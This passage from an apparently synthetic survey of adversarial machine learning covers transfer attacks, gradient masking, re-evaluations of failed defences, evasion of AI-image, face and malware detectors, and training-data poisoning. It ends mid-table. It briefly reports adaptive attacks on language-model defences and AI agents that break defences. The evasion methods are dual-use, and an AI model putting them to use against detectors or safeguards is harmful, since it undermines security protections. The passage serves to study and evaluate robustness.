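| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 33.1 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 41.4 | 45.6 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 75.7 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 90.4 |

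I-FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, fools the substitute on almost every image but transfers worse than a single step of FGSM. MI-FGSM adds momentum. At each step it updates a running direction,

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

and moves by the sign of gₜ₊₁. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier direction remains. Directions that recur from step to step build up, while those that depend on one particular point tend to cancel.

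DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before it computes each gradient, so the change has to work on many versions of the picture. MEF looks for a region where the loss is high at every nearby point. Another model's loss peaks in slightly different places, and a broad plateau is more likely to overlap with those peaks than a narrow peak is. OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, combines many image transformations with random changes to the input.

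Using several substitutes helps for a similar reason. When Wang and colleagues used MI-FGSM to attack four convolutional networks together, the attack had an average success rate of 54.4% on four transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, compared with 22.8% when they used ResNet-50 alone. Attacks also transfer better between similar models. The attack from ResNet-50 alone succeeded on 49.6% of images for the other three convolutional networks, more than twice its rate on the transformers.

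The success rates include images that a model would misclassify without any attack. This probably explains most of the 40% on the adversarially trained network, where FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all give nearly the same result. The differences between attacks are therefore more informative than the absolute figures.

Transferring a chosen wrong label is much harder. Even with 300 steps, OPS succeeded for only 33.8% of images on average across the 12 other models. The highest average was 53.0%, from L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to combine. L2T almost never succeeded against four of the five defences.

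### Unfair comparisons

Under the same conditions, several newer attacks did worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM, which steadies each step with gradients from nearby points, averaged 48.8% on the 12 others. Of two later methods, AdaMSI-FGM averaged 34.9% and AI-FGTM averaged 31.0%, which is lower than plain momentum. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to weak comparisons in the original papers. Some papers left out strong earlier attacks of the same type, and some compared image-transforming attacks only with attacks that don't transform images.

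Differences in set-up can also distort results. Newer downloadable weights for ResNet networks are more robust than the old ones, so the same attack may look weaker against them. Some studies test images with fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file can't store. Many recent attacks compute gradients on numerous copies of the image at each step. The benchmark doesn't correct for this, because it limits attacks to ten steps without equalising the number of gradient computations. Part of the lead of attacks such as MEF may therefore come from extra computation.

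### Combining a substitute with queries

An attacker who has a substitute model and can also query the target can use the substitute to guide the queries. Ma and colleagues and Xu and colleagues take gradients from one or more substitutes, add random directions, and query the target to measure how much each direction shortens the distance to the decision boundary. Directions from a misleading substitute then get little weight, but the attacker has still used queries to test them. Liu and colleagues caution that attacks guided by substitutes lose much of their advantage when the target has a very different design, such as a transformer when the substitute is a convolutional network.

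## When does a reported loss mislead?

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on the accuracy a model would keep against the best possible attack, because a better search might find adversarial inputs that the researchers missed. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while its designers have to show that no attack can succeed.

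Occasionally a proof limits how much loss a test could have missed. The most robust MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested kept an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, and its designers had proved that no attack within the budget could push it below 93.32%. The test had therefore missed at most 0.64 points of loss. Most networks have no such proof, so their true accuracy under attack could be as low as zero.

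### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients when adversarial inputs still exist but the gradients no longer help an attacker find them. For example, suppose a defender uses the two-input logistic model from the earlier sections, with a logit of 2x₁ − x₂ and an input of (0.6, 0.4), but rounds each value to the nearest tenth before it reaches the model. Very small changes to the input no longer affect the score, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original input. A researcher who ran only this attack would report no loss. But (0.3, 0.7) is still within the budget of 0.3 and still has a logit of −0.1, so the label can still be flipped.

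*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in heavily quantised networks, which store their numbers at low precision. Attackers can avoid it by building their inputs on a full-precision copy of the network and then using them against the quantised one.

Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which a defence's design can spoil the gradient, and a remedy for each:

- **Shattered gradients** come from numerical errors or from operations without a usable slope, such as rounding. The tester runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the awkward operation. For rounding, that function can simply return its input.
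- **Stochastic gradients** arise when the defence randomly alters the input or the network. The tester averages the gradient over many draws, as AutoAttack does for such networks.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** often arise when the defence runs a network many times in a row, for example to clean up the image. The tester rewrites the input in terms of other variables whose gradients remain usable.

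In the rounding example, ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient restores the original gradient, and FGSM again finds (0.3, 0.7). The substitution should apply only to the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward calculation, the attack became much weaker against one defence and useless against another.

### Weak settings and old attacks

A test can understate the loss even when the gradients are sound. One attack described earlier took ten steps of 0.01 and could therefore use only a third of its budget of 0.3. More steps don't necessarily solve the problem, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes. Cross-entropy levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and extremely small steps gave no better final results.

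The reported loss also depends on the software used to run the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes robustness tests as particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details, and Cinà and colleagues measured this effect. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result that all the tested attacks achieved together, with 100% as the maximum. On CIFAR-10, automatic PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A defence tested with the weaker version would look more robust than it is.

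Another drawback of testing against a fixed list of old attacks is that a defence may stop those attacks and little else. This has also happened in privacy research on defences against model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a trained model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers kept testing these defences with the same attacks and settings, even though the defences changed the gradients those attacks relied on. Some of the apparent privacy disappeared under adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

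### Warning signs

Some results make sense only if the attack is working badly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. An attacker who has the weights can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should do at least as well.
- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one, which has probably become stuck.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited.
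- A much larger budget does hardly any more damage.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial inputs where a gradient attack finds none.

In Croce and Hein's results, described earlier, Square did far more damage than FAB to one CIFAR-10 network, although only FAB uses gradients. The gap was much smaller on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where the same warning sign appeared but the white-box estimate was nearly right.

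Finding no signs of gradient masking is weaker evidence than finding them, especially if the black-box attack is weak. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with an attack that estimates the gradient from random changes to the input, mainly on classifiers that score an input by its similarity to training examples. PGD did more damage in every case except the Laplace RFC, and the paper concludes that only this model masks its gradients. The evidence that the Laplace RFC does so is strong, but the evidence that the others don't is weaker, because the rival attack used only 16 or 32 samples per estimate and could have lost to a PGD attack that was itself underperforming.

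*Fluently Lying* (2026) made a similar check on an object detector, EMS-YOLO. White-box attacks had a strong effect and transfer attacks had almost none, the opposite of what masked gradients usually produce. However, a transfer attack can also fail because the substitute is too different from the target, and the paper leaves query attacks and the full AutoAttack for later work.

### Published defences that failed a second test

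Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that were said, without proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks within each paper's original threat model reduced accuracy to 0% for four of these, 5% and 9% for two, and 55% for one. These figures are for the defences alone, although some of the papers had combined them with adversarial training. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, had accuracies of 47% and 15%. The nine cannot be ranked because the budgets and images differed.

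After 2018, designers knew they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, but many did so incompletely. In 2020 another group of researchers broke thirteen defences published at ICLR and two other leading conferences, all of which the designers had tried to test adaptively. The group chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result doesn't show how often defences fail in general.

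Croce and Hein's re-evaluation, from the same year, used AutoAttack to test more than 50 models from 35 papers. For eight of the 49 deterministic networks, accuracy was more than 30 points below the published figure. The largest drop was on an MNIST network, from 64.25% to zero. Among nine results for networks with random components, seven fell by more than 10 points, one of them from 47.6% to 9.9%. Since AutoAttack isn't tailored to any particular defence, the original researchers could have found most of these failures with a standard test.

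For 36 of the 49 deterministic networks, though, AutoAttack's result was within about 10 points of the published figure. One of them was the network, described earlier, that looked almost invulnerable to automatic PGD with cross-entropy. Its published figure was 43.2%, close to AutoAttack's 40.2%, so masked gradients don't always lead to an inflated claim.

AutoAttack can miss failures too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several later cases. Guo and colleagues built an attack that was stronger than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defences. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under certain settings. Kassis and colleagues re-examined diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to remove adversarial changes. Earlier tests had computed its gradients incorrectly and sampled too few of its random outcomes. When they corrected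 both mistakes, the defence's robustness collapsed.

The same has happened with defences for language models. In 2025, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve recent defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

### A defence that distorts its scores

A defender can try to mislead score-based attacks by changing the scores a classifier returns while keeping the label the same. A 2022 defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), does this. Fu and colleagues tested it in 2026 with an attack that accounts for the distortion.

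The attacker tries to reduce the margin L, the highest score minus the second-highest. The simpler version of the defence, AAA-linear, adjusts the scores so that the attacker instead observes

L′ = 2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and τ, set to 6 in the tests, is the length of the intervals into which the defence divides the margin. A true margin of 4 appears as 2. If the attacker improves the image and the true margin falls to 2, it appears as 4. The change seems to have made things worse, so an attack that keeps only apparent improvements discards it.

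This works until the attacker notices that the direction is reversed and starts looking for higher margins instead. AAA-sine, the second version, was meant to prevent that by making the observed margin rise in some parts of each interval and fall in others. Fu and colleagues responded with an attack that lowers the observed margin until it stops making progress, then raises it until that stops working, and keeps alternating.

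They also proposed a defence, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), which makes the observed margin jump between two lines so that neither direction is reliable. They tested it with an annealing attack, which sometimes accepts changes that look harmful in order to escape dead ends. All the attacks were versions of Square with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one network, RegNet-Y, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it originally classified correctly.

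| Defence | Standard attack | Alternating attack | Annealing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 6.9 | 61.5 |
| AAA-linear | 79.9 | 17.5 | 68.5 |
| AAA-sine | 61.7 | 41.5 | 62.6 |
| DLD | 76.4 | 77.7 | 66.3 |

Under the alternating attack, AAA-sine's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. AAA-linear had looked like the best defence under the standard attack, but it was much the worse of the two AAA versions under the alternating one. Two other networks showed the same reversal.

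Fu and colleagues present 66.3% as DLD's worst case, but that figure comes from a weak attack. It left even the undefended network with an accuracy of 61.5%, while the standard attack left it with 3.1%. The alternating attack was designed to beat AAA. An attack that copes with DLD's jumps without losing so much of its strength could reduce accuracy considerably further. Because AAA and DLD never change the label, they offer no protection against decision-based attacks.

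### When the loss is overstated

An attack can also look more damaging than it is, most often because the altered input no longer does what the attacker needs. Suppose an attack gets 760 of 950 detected malware files past a detector, but 570 of those no longer run. The attacker has only 190 working files, so the success rate is 20% instead of 80%. For images and text, the equivalent check is whether a person would still give the altered input its original label.

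Even a valid input may cause only a trivial error. Athalye and colleagues note that it may not matter much if an ImageNet classifier mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman. In their ImageNet tests, they therefore required the attack to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder to achieve and more likely to matter.

Rando and colleagues point out that many automated judges of attacks on language models count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. A user can also get a model to output harmful text by asking it to repeat text the user supplied, which reveals no meaningful new weakness. Researchers have no common standard for excluding such cases.

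A reported loss also misleads when the attacker has unrealistic access. A white-box result overstates the danger from an outsider who can send only a few queries. Some research on language models even lets the attacker retrain the model. Rando and colleagues observe that the same permission would make an attack on an image classifier trivial, since the attacker could train it to be inaccurate. A result is also uninformative if the attack exceeds the defence's stated budget. Athalye and colleagues say that exceeding it often makes adversarial inputs easy to find. They kept to the original budgets because only then would success disprove the original claims.

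Results also become outdated. A success rate measured on the old ResNet weights may overstate the loss for anyone using the newer, more robust weights. Old defences are also hard to rerun. When Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected image-classifier defences for *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of whether AI agents can break them, they started with 211 papers that had published code and could get the code to work for only 46. They warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so a successful attack on their version doesn't settle whether the original works.

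### Automated testing

Few researchers have a reason to retest a single defence because, according to Carlini and colleagues, the field doesn't usually regard breaking one as a research contribution. AI agents could do this work cheaply. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must produce adversarial versions of the images within a fixed L∞ limit. The agent breaks the defence if accuracy on these versions falls below half the accuracy on the original images. The benchmark includes 51 defences in their original research code or another researcher's version, and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises.

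In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 running in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, and made a single-step attack work on 13. It never found the remedy when a defence had masked gradients that pointed in unhelpful directions. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Runs cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

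The published version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has higher figures. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences in research code, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two were almost equal on the exercises, at 79% and 75%. Several agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. AI agents have become much better at programming since mid-2025, so current ones would probably break more.

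Running such an agent costs a few dollars per defence, so designers can reasonably do it before they publish. *Claudini* (2026), in which an AI agent develops new attack algorithms for use against language models, argues that automated attacks of this kind should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. Talluri's AUTO-ART software screens models for masked gradients before the computationally intensive attacks begin. On CIFAR-10 models, 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients and the other 8% were false alarms. These figures don't measure how many cases it missed.

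An AI agent's failure to break a defence is much harder to interpret than its success, which anyone can verify by running the defence on the altered images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 research defences, but in 20 of those cases it never got the defence running properly, so those results don't measure robustness. Designers who cite a failed automated attack therefore need to show that the agent ran the real defence and had gradients that pointed towards errors.

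## How much do image classifiers lose?

Image classifiers are the easiest to compare, because most researchers test them on the same few datasets, with the same limits on how much an attack can change each image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on the networks it lists. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, and it ranks each network by the lowest accuracy found.

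### Ordinary networks and the most robust ones

The leaderboard includes one ordinary network for comparison, which classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, it gets none of them right. Most of the other networks have had adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial inputs generated during training, and they keep much more of their accuracy.

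In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust networks from the leaderboard. The best one for CIFAR-10 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. This network uses MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their averages. RobustBench lists a lower robust accuracy for it, 73.10%, measured with a version of PGD that uses Athalye and colleagues' remedy for shattered gradients.

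The same network without MeanSparse therefore ranks first. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Under the tailored attack, the network does slightly worse with MeanSparse than without it, although MeanSparse had seemed to add 1.6 points. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. There, the tailored attack cut a MeanSparse network's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the same network without MeanSparse.

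The best ImageNet network in Bunzel's survey, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255, also uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy may be too high as well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a better result in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images, and it reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. The survey covers only networks on the leaderboard and leaves this one out.

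The table compares the average network in Bunzel's survey with the best figures, in per cent.

| Pictures and budget | Average, clean | Average, attacked | Best, clean | Best, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 75.2 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

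Even the best CIFAR-10 network loses about a fifth of its correct answers at 8/255, and the best CIFAR-100 network loses more than two-fifths. The ImageNet network loses only 15%, but the attack's perturbation budget is half as large. The averages include defences that failed almost completely, such as those of four of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks, which have robust accuracies below 2%. The best L2 figure comes from another MeanSparse network and may be too high.

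Small differences between ImageNet results mean little, because researchers usually attack only a sample of the pictures. Wang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 59.6% for the network Swin-L on 5,000 pictures, the same number the leaderboard uses. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% on 1,000 pictures, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the leaderboard. The best figure reached 65.87% by October 2020, then rose by only about 8 points over the next four years. According to Bunzel, the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

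### What the budgets look like to a person

With a budget of 8/255, a mid-grey value of 128 can move between 120 and 136. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, it can move between 124 and 132. Changes of this size are hard to see in most photographs. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates changes made at 8/255 by magnifying them 15 times to make them visible.

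Even small changes can alter what a picture shows, especially in CIFAR-10, where each picture has only 32 × 32 pixels. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy under such attacks would level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer matched their original labels. A perfect score at 8/255 is therefore not a sensible target. Their network falls about 16 points short of 90%, compared with about 26 points short of 100%.

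The L2 budget of 0.5 is much tighter than the L∞ budget of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.7. This is more than three times the L2 limit, which helps explain why networks keep more of their accuracy in the L2 test.

### How the loss grows with the budget

Accuracy fell to zero at 8/255, but much smaller changes can also cause large losses. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) gives results for a budget of 1/255, which lets an attacker change each colour value by one brightness step. The networks in this study learned from condensed datasets, which replace a large collection with a few artificial pictures per category, so they are less accurate than ordinary networks even without an attack. With 50 pictures per category, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of one baseline from 69.81% to 43.00% on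 CIFAR-10 and from 51.10% to 13.49% on CIFAR-100. The attack thus removed 38% of the correct answers on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100.

The loss also depends on how widely the attacker can spread the change across the picture. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested six ImageNet networks first trained on unlabelled pictures. The one-pixel attack, which can change a single pixel by any amount, lowered their accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. One setting of PGD, which makes small changes across the whole picture, lowered it to between 0% and 8.6%, because the effects of many small changes add up.

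### Detectors of AI-generated images

The small-change test fits well when someone wants to pass off an AI-generated picture as a photograph, because they can alter the file directly and need the picture to look unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues tested three detectors that rely on reconstructing a picture. DIRE runs the picture backwards through an image generator until it becomes noise, then forwards again, and measures the difference between the result and the original. Generators tend to reproduce AI-generated pictures more accurately than real ones, so a small difference suggests a fake. LaRE² makes a faster, one-step version of this measurement on a compressed form of the picture. AEROBLADE only compresses and decompresses the picture, then compares the difference from the original with a threshold.

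The researchers prepared a separate version of each detector for each of four image generators, making 12 detectors in total. Each test set contained 5,000 real ImageNet photographs and 5,000 pictures from one generator. The white-box attack used 100 steps of automatic PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. It tried to make real pictures look fake and fake pictures look real, and it reduced the accuracy of all 12 detectors to nearly zero. With a budget of 1/255, AEROBLADE was still about 20% accurate, while DIRE still failed completely.

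These detectors are fragile because the difference they measure is tiny. The attack on DIRE changed this difference by about 90% of its original size, which almost obscured it.

In the black-box tests, the researchers built the altered pictures against one type of detector and tried them on another. They averaged the results over all 16 combinations of the generators used to train the two detectors. In 12 of these, the generators also differed, so the attacker knew neither the target's method nor its training data. Average accuracy for the six pairs of detector types was between 49.3% and 52.0%.

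The researchers conclude that a detector with 50% accuracy was usually putting every picture in the same class rather than guessing. Half of each test set was real, so a detector that labels everything "real" or everything "fake" is right exactly half the time. As evidence, they report results on images of pure noise. AEROBLADE labeled all of them real, whichever generator it was prepared for, while DIRE trained on one of the generators, ADM, labeled all of them fake.

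This test is indirect because noise differs from an attacked photograph. For AEROBLADE, the accuracies are better evidence. They averaged 50.00% with no variation between combinations, whereas guessing on 10,000 pictures would typically produce deviations of about half a point. When attacks from LaRE² targeted DIRE, accuracy varied by 4.3 points around an average of 52.0%, so some of those detectors still partly separated the classes.

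A forger benefits if the detector calls every picture real, because every fake then gets through. If it calls every picture fake, the forger gains nothing, though the same changes could discredit genuine photographs. Overall accuracy is 50% in both cases, so telling them apart requires separate error rates for real and fake pictures.

Random noise of the same maximum size reduced accuracy less. With this noise added to pictures from FLUX, a recent generator, DIRE was still about 85% accurate and LaRE² about 75%. The transferred changes must therefore do something more specific than degrade the picture.

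### Face recognition under changes of appearance

A face-recognition network converts each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. An attacker who wants to avoid recognition has to lower the score below the threshold. The changes to the photograph can be plainly visible, as long as the face still looks like the same person.

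Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, developed such an attack, called BoundStyle. It finds the internal code from which the face generator StyleGAN3 would reproduce a photograph, then follows the gradient to a nearby code that lowers the similarity score. The new picture differs in attributes such as apparent age, pose and lighting. The budget limits the L2 norm of the change in the code, so it can't be compared with a budget for changes to pixels.

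The researchers tested seven networks on pairs of photographs from two collections of faces, 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face. Both photographs in a pair showed the same person, and the attacker altered one of them with white-box access to the network. The threshold gave an FPR of 1% on unaltered LFW photographs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the networks still matched, averaged over all seven.

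| Edit budget | LFW | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 81.3 |
| 1.5 | 86.0 | 72.6 |
| 2 | 74.1 | 59.7 |
| 3 | 45.8 | 37.1 |

Raising the budget from 1 to 2 increased the loss from 6 points to 25 on LFW and from 18 to 39 on VGG-Face. Results at the largest budget overstate the harm, because people also became much worse at recognising the faces, and Shapira and colleagues treat that budget as a stress test. For a single network at a budget of 2, the margin of error is about 6 points on LFW and 8 on VGG-Face.

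BoundStyle also transferred well. At the largest budget, its success rate against a network the attacker had not used was on average 76% of the white-box rate on LFW and 86% on VGG-Face, compared with 43% and 68% for DiffPrivate, an older attack. Simple filters such as JPEG compression restored up to 31.5 percentage points of accuracy against DiffPrivate but at most 6 against BoundStyle, so DiffPrivate seems to rely partly on faint pixel noise.

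These results concern people who avoid a match. Impersonating a particular person is usually harder. The researchers also assumed that the attacker submits a digital file, for example when uploading a picture to social media or opening an account online. Somebody who walks past a camera can change their make-up or pose, but can't exactly reproduce a digital edit.

### Stickers and other physical objects

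A physical attack has to work despite camera errors and changes in distance, angle and light. Faint changes to individual pixels are unlikely to work under these conditions, so attackers use larger, visible patterns. For example, researchers have made eyeglasses and hats that mislead face-recognition systems.

In the best-known test with road signs, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2018). A road-sign classifier gave the sign the wrong label the attackers had chosen in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

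This shows that a physical change can keep working as the viewpoint changes, but not how often a car would fail to stop. A vehicle's camera records the same sign in many frames, and the vehicle may combine these images with a map or data from other sensors. The figure also applies to only one classifier, and newer systems could be more or less vulnerable.

A classifier that is accurate at 8/255 may still misclassify signs with stickers like these. A black sticker on a white letter can change a colour value by nearly 255 steps, around 30 times the 8-step limit, although it leaves most of the sign unchanged.

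### Does robustness to small changes matter in practice?

The standard test leaves out stickers, make-up, changes of pose and most other changes a person would notice. It also covers only one norm at a time. The billion-parameter network from Wang and colleagues classifies 71.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly under its L∞ budget but only 46.7% under an L1 budget of 75, which allows larger changes to fewer values. MultiRobustBench, another leaderboard, therefore tests CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack, including distortion and recolouring, each at 20 strengths.

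Critics of the small-change test can point out that it predicts little about other attacks. Shapira and colleagues found that training a face-recognition network on small pixel changes altered its accuracy against BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction. A high rank for resisting pixel changes would therefore have been a poor guide to how well the network handles changes in age or lighting.

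Resisting small changes also does not make a network classify images as people do. On the disputed images from Reznik and colleagues, robust networks agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another. The researchers acknowledge that other studies have found that images designed to control the outputs of adversarially trained networks also influence human judgements. Robust networks may therefore share some features with human vision but draw the boundaries between categories in different places.

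The maintainers of RobustBench defend their choice of small changes partly because these are the most studied, and because a standard test helps to separate defences that work from those that only seem to. They also cite research in which robustness to small changes helped networks handle unfamiliar kinds of change and adapt to new tasks, and made their decisions easier to interpret. Results from Wang and colleagues give limited support to the claim about unfamiliar changes. Their network, trained only against L∞ changes, also beat earlier L∞-trained networks by about 14 points under an L2 budget and 13 under an L1 budget. But these are still small changes to pixels, and the face-recognition result suggests that the benefit may not extend to changes of appearance.

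The test's relevance depends on what the attacker can do. For a detector of AI-generated images, the test describes a realistic attack, and a detector that fails at 1/255 is unsafe against anyone who can compute its gradients. An attacker who can also make visible changes to the file can do at least as much damage as the test measures, so robust accuracy is then an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy under attack. A physical attacker can make much larger changes but cannot control individual pixels. The resulting loss could be larger or smaller than the benchmark figure, and only tests with real objects and cameras can measure it.

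## How much do malware and fraud detectors lose, in tests and in the field?

Someone who uploads a picture can set every pixel to any value, but a malware file must still run and do its damage after it is altered. The changes to the file don't have to be small, though, because nobody has to recognise it by sight. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that a program with 1,000 changed bytes is still malware if it still behaves maliciously. They count changed bytes to measure how difficult an attack is and to compare defences, but don't treat the count as a limit that attackers must respect.

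### From features back to a working file

A Windows program consists of headers that describe it and sections that hold its code and data. The format has redundant fields and unused space, so attackers can often change a file without affecting how it runs. They can add content the program never uses, edit its descriptive information, replace instructions with equivalent ones, or compress the program into a file that unpacks itself when it starts.

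Research on detectors that score a file's features often uses EMBER, a public dataset with a ready-made detector. Its 2018 feature format turns each Windows program into 2,381 numbers (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025, *EMBER2024*). These include the file's size, the functions it imports, how often each byte value occurs, and statistics about any readable text. The detector, a large set of decision trees, combines the numbers into a score.

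An attacker can't change these numbers one at a time. Suppose a program takes up 1 MB, 60% of which is compressed data, and a high share of compressed data raises a detector's malware score. The program needs that data, so the attacker can halve the share to 30% only by adding 1 MB of other content, which also doubles the file size and changes the byte counts. If large files also get higher scores, part of the gain disappears. A search that altered only the numbers might produce a low share of compressed data and a 1 MB file size, but there may be no working version of the program with both values.

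Decision trees also lack a useful gradient, because a tree's output stays the same until an input crosses a cut-off, and then it jumps. Attacks on EMBER therefore work by trial and error, like the query attacks on image classifiers.

### Files altered to pass EMBER

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five such attack programs on two collections of real Windows malware. Three of the programs used EMBER's verdicts as feedback. For each file, they kept the altered version with the lowest EMBER score, preferring versions no more than 50% larger than the original.

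| | Sorted by malware family | Sorted by malware type |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the collection | 44,607 | 34,327 |
| Caught by EMBER before alteration | 18,750 (42.1%) | 25,204 (73.4%) |
| Of these, passed after alteration | 18,441 (98.4%) | 23,239 (92.2%) |
| Still caught, as a share of the collection | 0.7% | 5.7% |

The success rates of 98.4% and 92.2% are calculated only over files that EMBER detected before the attack. EMBER missed more than half of the family collection even without an attack, so its TPR could not fall as far there. The attack had a higher success rate on that collection, but TPR fell by about 41 percentage points, compared with about 68 on the other.

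The last row assumes that attackers leave a file alone if EMBER already misses it, since an attacker who can check the verdict would send the original. Košťál and Jureček altered those files too, and in the family collection this made EMBER flag 3,001 files that it had previously missed.

The strict threshold may explain some of the early misses. The researchers flagged files that scored above 0.871, a value chosen to keep the false positive rate below 0.1% for an older version of EMBER. They did not measure that rate again for the version they used.

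Newer detectors did much better. EMBER2024, a successor trained on files from 2023 and 2024, caught 97.6% of the family collection before alteration. Few of Košťál and Jureček's attacks on it succeeded, and they concluded that none of their programs could beat advanced detectors within reasonable limits on time and file size. They also submitted some of the files to VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Most of the ten leading products resisted the attacks, while several less prominent ones missed many altered files. The products could do better in normal use, because the VirusTotal versions may lack features that customers have, such as cloud analysis.

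Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered files still worked. They acknowledge that the attack programs, which should preserve a file's behaviour, sometimes produce faulty results. Late in the project, they discovered that one program had returned the same output for different files 2,475 times and had returned a file unchanged 502 times. They replaced these files, but other faults could remain. The 98.4% is therefore an upper limit on the share of caught files that these attacks turned into working, undetected malware.

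Altered files can do further damage if they are later labelled harmless and added to a detector's training data, which is a form of poisoning. Košťál and Jureček trained a new EMBER-style detector on the family collection, and it missed 26.1% of the altered files. It missed 92.8% when altered files wrongly labelled harmless made up 0.5% of the training data. Its results on ordinary files hardly changed, so routine tests would not have revealed the problem.

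### Detectors with several stages

Antivirus products usually combine several methods, and an attack that beats one of them may fail against another. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a detector with three stages modelled on commercial ones:

1. Signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware, block any file that matches.
2. A static model scores the file's EMBER features without running it.
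3. A dynamic model scores a record of what the program does in an emulator, a simulated computer.

The researchers set the detector's final threshold to give an FPR of about 1%. They then took 700 malware samples, 100 from each of seven families, and added unused content to them. The attacks differed in what the attacker knew. In the standard version of the detector, the signatures stopped the following shares:

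| What the attacker knows | Attacks stopped by signatures |
|---|---|
| Neither the signatures nor the static model | About 75% |
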